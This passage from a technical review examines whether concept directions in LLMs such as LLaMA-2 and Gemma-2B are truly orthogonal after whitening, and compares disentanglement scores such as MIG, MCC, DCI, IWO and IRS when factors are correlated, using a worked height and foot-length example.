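The main objection to all this evidence is that right angles are what we should expect by default. As an earlier section explained, the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For LLaMA-2 this is

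1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016,

so about 95% of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. The 27 concepts form 351 pairs. If their directions were random, we would expect only about one pair to have a cosine further from zero than 0.047.

High dimension alone does not make separate concepts orthogonal, as the ordinary inner product's failure on Gemma-2B shows. A model's word vectors may vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes many of them overlap. Whitening removes this unevenness regardless of what the words mean.

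Some of the overlap between related concepts may also come from how their vectors are calculated. The differences between "accept" and "accepts" and between "accept" and "accepted" are both found by subtracting the vector for "accept". Even if the three word vectors were random and equally long, the cosine between the two differences would be about 0.5.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024). Their main target was a follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), which deals with categories such as animals and mammals. Making a model more likely to mention an animal should not change the odds of it mentioning a mammal rather than a bird. The follow-up therefore predicts that the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the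 step from "animal" to "mammal". The paper reports this pattern in Gemma-2B across hundreds of categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on invented categories, each containing about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". They also tested joy and sadness, and tried replacing the model's trained word vectors with random ones. The right angles appeared every time. They proved that if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy would fit the prediction. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, so the argument holds only approximately for real models.

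The survey by Lee and colleagues accepts the criticism and says that these findings weakened the claim about causally separable concepts.

### The reply and its baselines

Kiho Park, replying to an earlier version of the criticism, agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed the result for emotions. The critics' plot had not used an estimated direction for joy. When Park estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening doesn't make all directions perpendicular.

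The critics had expected a negative cosine between joy and sadness because they are opposites. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), the earlier version, reports the original team's reply that some texts make both words more likely. Golechha and colleagues still worried about what this would mean for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

Park also described new baselines for the hierarchy result. In some, the team shuffled the vectors among the words. In others, they estimated the directions for a category and its parent from separate sets of words.

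| Comparison | Right angle? |
|---|---|
| Real category and its real parent | Yes |
| Real category and a random parent | No |
| Shuffled vectors, overlapping words | Yes |
| Shuffled vectors, separate words | No |
| Real vectors, separate words | Yes |

The random-parent comparison is weak. If the directions for a category and a random parent are perpendicular and equally long, the vector from the random parent to the category has a cosine of −0.71 with the random parent. Lee and colleagues make the general point that the baseline fails simply because the random vector has nonzero length.

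Comparing categories that share no words is a much better test, because shuffled vectors produce right angles only when the categories share words. The real vectors produce them either way, so the pattern does reflect something about meaning. The pattern may still have a simple source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces such patterns to which words tend to appear together, and looks for them in both Gemma and word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words.

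This result also does not support the claim about causally separable concepts. "Animal" and "mammal" are not separable, since nothing can be a mammal without being an animal. The best-controlled evidence therefore concerns a different kind of relation from the one between gender and language.

### What a convincing test would need

A test of the original claim should compare separable concepts with a random baseline that shuffles the word vectors but keeps the same number of word pairs and the same shared words. It should also include concepts that cannot vary freely. Random directions already have cosines of about 0.016, so the results would support the claim only if separable pairs were reliably closer to perpendicular than that, or stayed perpendicular where the baseline predicts an overlap.

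It should also change one concept and check that the other stays the same in the text the model then writes. A random intervention would probably leave the second concept unchanged too, so the first must also change as intended. Intervening in the middle layers would help, because Lee and colleagues report that steering often works best there, although the theorems cover only the last layer.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied 28 contrasts between languages in three newer models. They acknowledged that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-right angles by itself, so they looked at which pairs departed from a right angle. The overlaps followed known similarities between languages, which random directions would not explain. Adding language directions to the models' text vectors shifted the odds of particular words but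 gave only limited control over the text that the models generated.

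## How can a claimed separation be tested?

Researchers usually test a method on data whose true factors they know. They compare the learned coordinates with those factors and compute a score, normally between 0 and 1. Several common scores work well when the factors are independent but can rank an entangled code above a separated one when the factors are correlated.

### A perfect code with a low score

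Chen and colleagues introduced one of these scores, the *mutual information gap* (MIG), in the same paper as β-TCVAE. For each factor, it takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about that factor and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger:

MIG = average over factors v of [I(z₍₁₎; v) − I(z₍₂₎; v)] / H(v).

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the coordinates with the highest and second-highest mutual information with v, and dividing by the entropy H(v) keeps the score between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the second coordinate's mutual information so that the score falls when a code rotates the factors or stores one of them twice.

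In the invented population from earlier, 45% of people are tall with long feet, 45% are short with short feet, and each mixed combination makes up 5%. Suppose one coordinate records without error whether someone is tall, and another whether they have long feet. The first carries 1 bit of information about height. The second carries 0.53 bits about height, because 90% of people with long feet are tall. The gap is therefore 0.47 for height and, by symmetry, for foot length, so a code that records each factor perfectly in its own coordinate has an MIG of only 0.47.

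Replacing the second coordinate with "match", which is 1 for people who are tall with long feet or short with short feet, gives an entangled code, because match depends on both factors. But 90% of tall people and 90% of short people match, so match carries no information about height, and none about foot length either. The gap is 1 for height and 0.53 for foot length, and the MIG is 0.77.

| Code | MIG in the correlated population | MIG if all four combinations are equally common |
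|---|---|---|
| Height and foot length | 0.47 | 1 |
| Height and match | 0.77 | 0.5 |

A simple remedy, suggested by the last column, is to train on correlated data but calculate the score on uncorrelated data. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) does this because it was unclear which scores, if any, could be trusted under correlation. Hu and Chen do the same. If no balanced dataset exists, a researcher with labels can give the rare combinations more weight, in this case nine times as much. Neither is possible if some combinations never occur.

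### Scores based on correlation and prediction

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between each factor and the coordinate paired with it. Each factor is paired with a different coordinate, using the pairing that gives the highest average. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning and found that 25 used the MCC, far more than used any other score.

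Mixing foot length into the height coordinate lowers that coordinate's correlation with height. The drop is much smaller when the two factors are correlated than when they are independent, because a correlated foot length also predicts height well. The table gives the MCC for three pairs of coordinates, with height and foot length in standard units.

| Coordinates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.99 |
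|---|---|---|---|
| Height and foot length | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each factor plus half the other | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Size and proportion | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The second row follows a formula that Joshi and colleagues derived. They conclude that the MCC of an entangled code approaches 1 as the correlation does. The third row shows that this isn't true of every mixture. Proportion is a difference between the two factors, so it becomes almost unrelated to either as their correlation rises. VAEs trained on correlated data tend to learn something like size and proportion, so the MCC may detect their usual failure but miss a milder one.

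*DCI* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To calculate it, researchers train a predictor for each factor, using all the coordinates, and record how much each predictor relies on each coordinate. The disentanglement part gives coordinate i a score of

Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / log d,

where d is the number of factors and pᵢ lists the shares of the coordinate's importance that go to each factor. The score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness is the reverse, measuring whether each factor relies on a single coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

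DCI relies on independence less directly than MIG does. A predictor that already has an exact height coordinate gains nothing from foot length, however strongly the two are correlated. But if the height coordinate is noisy, the predictor will use both, and the score will fall. The pairwise entanglement score of Träuble and colleagues uses the same kind of importance weights but is computed for two factors at a time.

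The fourth common measure, R², is the share of each factor's variance that a regression on the whole code can explain. It is 1 for a code made of height and foot length, however correlated they are, but it is also 1 for a code made of size and proportion, since we can calculate height and foot length from those.

### Correlated factors and factors tied by a rule

Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to distinguish two ways in which factors can depend on each other. A thermostat may make the temperature and the current rise and fall together, but neither determines the other, so each keeps its own degree of freedom. Voltage, however, always equals current times resistance, and resistance depends on temperature by a fixed formula. Only two of the four quantities can therefore vary freely, even though an engineer can measure each one separately.

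Height and foot length are an example of the first kind, and total cholesterol and its components are an example of the second. A program can find something real either by giving voltage a coordinate or by leaving it out because current and resistance already determine it. Joshi and colleagues argue that in such cases the right list of factors depends on the task.

The scores themselves were tested on codes built by formula rather than produced by trained networks, so any misleading result had to come from the score. Most of these tests used 1,000 examples and five or ten factors.

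| Code | Score | Result | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with factor correlations rising to 0.99 | MIG | Fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 | False negative |
| Linear mixture of highly correlated factors | MCC | Up to 0.97 | False positive |
| Perfect, but one factor is a function of another | DCI disentanglement | Below 1 | False negative |
| Only one of ten independent factors kept | MCC | 1 | False positive |
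| Linear mixture with ten coordinates per factor | DCI disentanglement | About 0.80 | False positive |
| Random numbers, with half as many coordinates as examples | MCC | 0.83 | False positive |

They also tested codes that left out a redundant factor. When the missing factor was a function of one other factor, R² and DCI correctly showed almost no loss. When it depended on two others, as voltage does, both scores wrongly indicated a loss of information, and none of the other scores reflected the redundancy either.

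They recommend R² for correlated factors because it was the least affected by correlation. But R² is stable because it doesn't measure how the code divides up the information, so it can't show that a method has separated anything. They also count it as a fault that DCI gives linear mixtures scores near zero, even when every factor is recoverable. That is a fault only if recovering the factors up to a linear mixture is good enough, and a measure of disentanglement should score such mixtures low.

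The result for random numbers matters for language models, where researchers may have thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples. Joshi and colleagues distrust the MCC whenever there is more than one coordinate for every ten examples. But their approximation for a random code's score, √(2 log m / n) with m coordinates and n examples, depends much more on n than on m. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, it gives only about 0.05, although the ratio of coordinates to examples is the same as in the table. They also suggest reporting the score of a random code of the same size, which avoids the need for a fixed threshold.

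### Minimal and sufficient coordinates

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that even a perfect code for a fruit's shape carries information about its colour, because most banana-shaped fruits are yellow. They therefore allow a coordinate to predict other factors, as long as it adds no information about them once its own factor is known. This criterion is close to the conditional independence that Funke and colleagues recommended for training.

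Their definition has two parts. A coordinate z is *minimal* for a factor y if all its information about the observation x concerns y, and *sufficient* if it contains everything that x reveals about y. They measure the two as

minimality = I(z; y) / I(z; x)

sufficiency = I(z; y) / I(y; x).

A whole code gets two scores. Its minimality is the average over coordinates, using the best factor for each, and its sufficiency is the average over factors, using the best coordinate for each. In the population of tall and short people, the code for height and foot length scores 1 on both at any correlation. The code for height and match scores 0.5 for minimality and 0.77 for sufficiency, so this measure ranks the two codes correctly without balanced data.

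Almudévar and Ortega compared their measures with six others on artificial codes for four factors, varying how dependent the factors were and how much the code mixed them. Only minimality and sufficiency behaved as they wanted in every case. When they added irrelevant variation to the coordinates, only minimality fell.

One of their requirements is debatable, however. They want the score of a mixed code to rise as the factors become more dependent, whereas Joshi and colleagues want it to depend only on the code. For example, a coordinate could count how many of "tall" and "long feet" are true of someone, as a crude measure of size. Its minimality for height is 0.33 if the factors are independent, 0.66 if their correlation is 0.8, and 1 if the two always go together. A score that rises this way may suit prediction in the same population, but changing the coordinate alters both height and feet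 whatever the correlation.

They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets. Sufficiency best predicted how accurately a classifier could identify a factor from one coordinate with 1,000 examples. It remained the best predictor as they made the factors more dependent, while the other scores became much less reliable. This result partly follows from the definition of sufficiency, which measures how much one coordinate reveals about a factor. The method also needs labels and divides continuous coordinates into bins, which becomes impractical when a factor has several dimensions.

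### Perpendicular directions inside a code

Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, argue that most scores depend too much on which axes a code uses. If a code rotates height and foot length by 45 degrees, every coordinate mixes the two factors, but they still vary along perpendicular directions in the code. Such a code gets the maximum score on their *importance-weighted orthogonality* (IWO) metric, which measures whether the factors' directions in the code are perpendicular, not whether their effects on the observation are.

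For each factor, they train networks to predict it from the code while removing one dimension at a time, always the least useful one. The increase in error at each step shows how important the lost dimension was. This yields a set of perpendicular directions bₗ for each factor, with importance weights αₗ that sum to 1. For factors j and k,

IWO = 1 − Σₗ Σₘ √(αₗ⁽ʲ⁾ αₘ⁽ᵏ⁾) (bₗ⁽ʲ⁾ · bₘ⁽ᵏ⁾)².

If each factor has a single direction, the importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) of two factors is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their directions. In one test with ten coordinates and five factors, a random rotation lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.99 to 0.21 but left IWO at 0.98.

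Geyer and colleagues then scored 2,160 codes from six kinds of VAE on six datasets and checked whether higher scores correlated with better predictions of the factors. The table shows these correlations averaged over the six kinds of VAE.

| Predictor | DCI disentanglement | MIG | IWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

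Random forests split the data on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when factors line up with coordinates. The other two predictors can combine coordinates freely, and perpendicular directions matter more for them. Exceptions included β-TCVAE with a neural network, where the correlation with IWO was −0.28.

These results show which codes are easy to read on datasets built mostly from independent factors. When factors are correlated, IWO depends on the scale of the coordinates. Size and proportion score 1 in their original units. If we rescale each to variance 1, as a VAE's prior encourages, the directions for height and foot length have a cosine of 0.8 and the score falls to 0.36. Even when a code has an IWO of 1, we may need labels to find the rotation that aligns its coordinates with the factors.

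### Changing one factor and holding the rest

A more direct test is to change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see which coordinates change. In the earlier example, lengthening someone's feet without changing their height changes both coordinates of a code for size and proportion, but only one coordinate of a code for height and foot length. The correlation between height and foot length in the population doesn't affect either result.

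Suter and colleagues turned this into a score in 2019, as part of the work in which they gave their causal definition of disentanglement. Their *interventional robustness score* (IRS) fixes the factor that a coordinate is meant to capture, sets the other factors to every possible value, and records the largest shift in the coordinate's average. It then averages these shifts over the values of the fixed factor:

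IRS = 1 − (average largest shift with the factor fixed) / (largest shift with nothing fixed).

If half of all people have long feet, the coordinate that counts "tall" and "long feet" averages 1.5 when height is fixed at tall. Setting foot length then moves the count to 1 or 2, a shift of 0.5. The shift is the same for short people. With nothing fixed, the count can differ from its average of 1 by as much as 1, so the IRS is 0.5. The IRS is the same at every correlation, whereas the coordinate's minimality rose from 0.33 to 1.

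In a test on simple shapes, Suter and colleagues found a coordinate that ranked in the top 18% for DCI-style importance but the bottom 4% for robustness. It tracked the shape's size closely but also changed considerably when the shape moved or rotated. Almudévar and Ortega later found that minimality consistently agreed with the IRS across their encoders, while most other scores were weakly or negatively related to it.

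The IRS does not measure whether a code is complete. Two copies of the height coordinate would both score 1 even though foot length is missing, so the IRS needs to be used with another criterion, such as sufficiency. It also uses the largest shift, so one unusual setting can determine the score.

Observational scores need only labelled examples. An interventional test also needs a way to produce the same scene with one factor changed, such as a simulator, a laboratory or an editing tool. It also requires deciding what counts as changing that factor alone. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) offers a practical version for real data, which applies a controlled transformation to one factor and measures how much worse a small predictor becomes at identifying another. A drop in performance may indicate entanglement, but it could also occur because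 the transformed examples look unlike anything in the predictor's training data.

### When no intervention is possible

Suter and colleagues showed how to estimate their score from labelled observations if the factors do not cause one another. In the correlated population, the average count among tall people is 1.9, because 90% of them have long feet. To estimate the average count if someone set height to tall, we take the averages for tall people with long feet (2) and with short feet (1), and weight them by how common each foot length is overall. Each foot length makes up half the population, so the estimate is 1.5, the same as the average under the intervention.

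*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related check called T-MEX. For each coordinate and factor, it tests whether the two are still dependent when all the other factors are statistically held fixed. Among people of the same height, for example, a coordinate that encodes height should not vary with foot length, but one that encodes overall size does. T-MEX counts the results that differ from what a correct code would give, so 0 is the best score.

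In one simulation by Yao and colleagues, a well-trained coordinate for the first of three causally related factors had an R² of 0.998 with that factor and 0.75 and 0.80 with the other two. When they deliberately mixed the other two factors into the coordinate, the values fell to 0.94, 0.54 and 0.66, so the mixed coordinate looks less contaminated by R² than the original. T-MEX averaged 0.12 for the original coordinate and 2.00 for the mixed one.

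They also applied T-MEX to 2,400 models that detect grooming in videos of ants, some of them exposed to a pathogen. The test checked whether a model's output depended on exposure among frames with the same true behaviour, since such dependence would distort the estimated effect of the pathogen. Among models with over 80% accuracy, those that passed gave significantly less biased estimates.

All these substitutes rely on people who differ in one factor and share the others. At a correlation of 0.8, foot length still varies by about 0.9 cm among people of the same height, so they can be compared. At 0.99 it varies by only 0.2 cm, and measurement error could easily hide the difference. If a rule ties the factors together completely, no such people exist.

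They also need the true factor values, at least for a test set. Suter and colleagues note that without those values, researchers have relied on changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the decoder's images. If raising a coordinate makes a pictured person taller and also lengthens their feet, a viewer can see that height and foot length are entangled. But the viewer has to know which factors to look for, and a small change in the feet is easy to miss.
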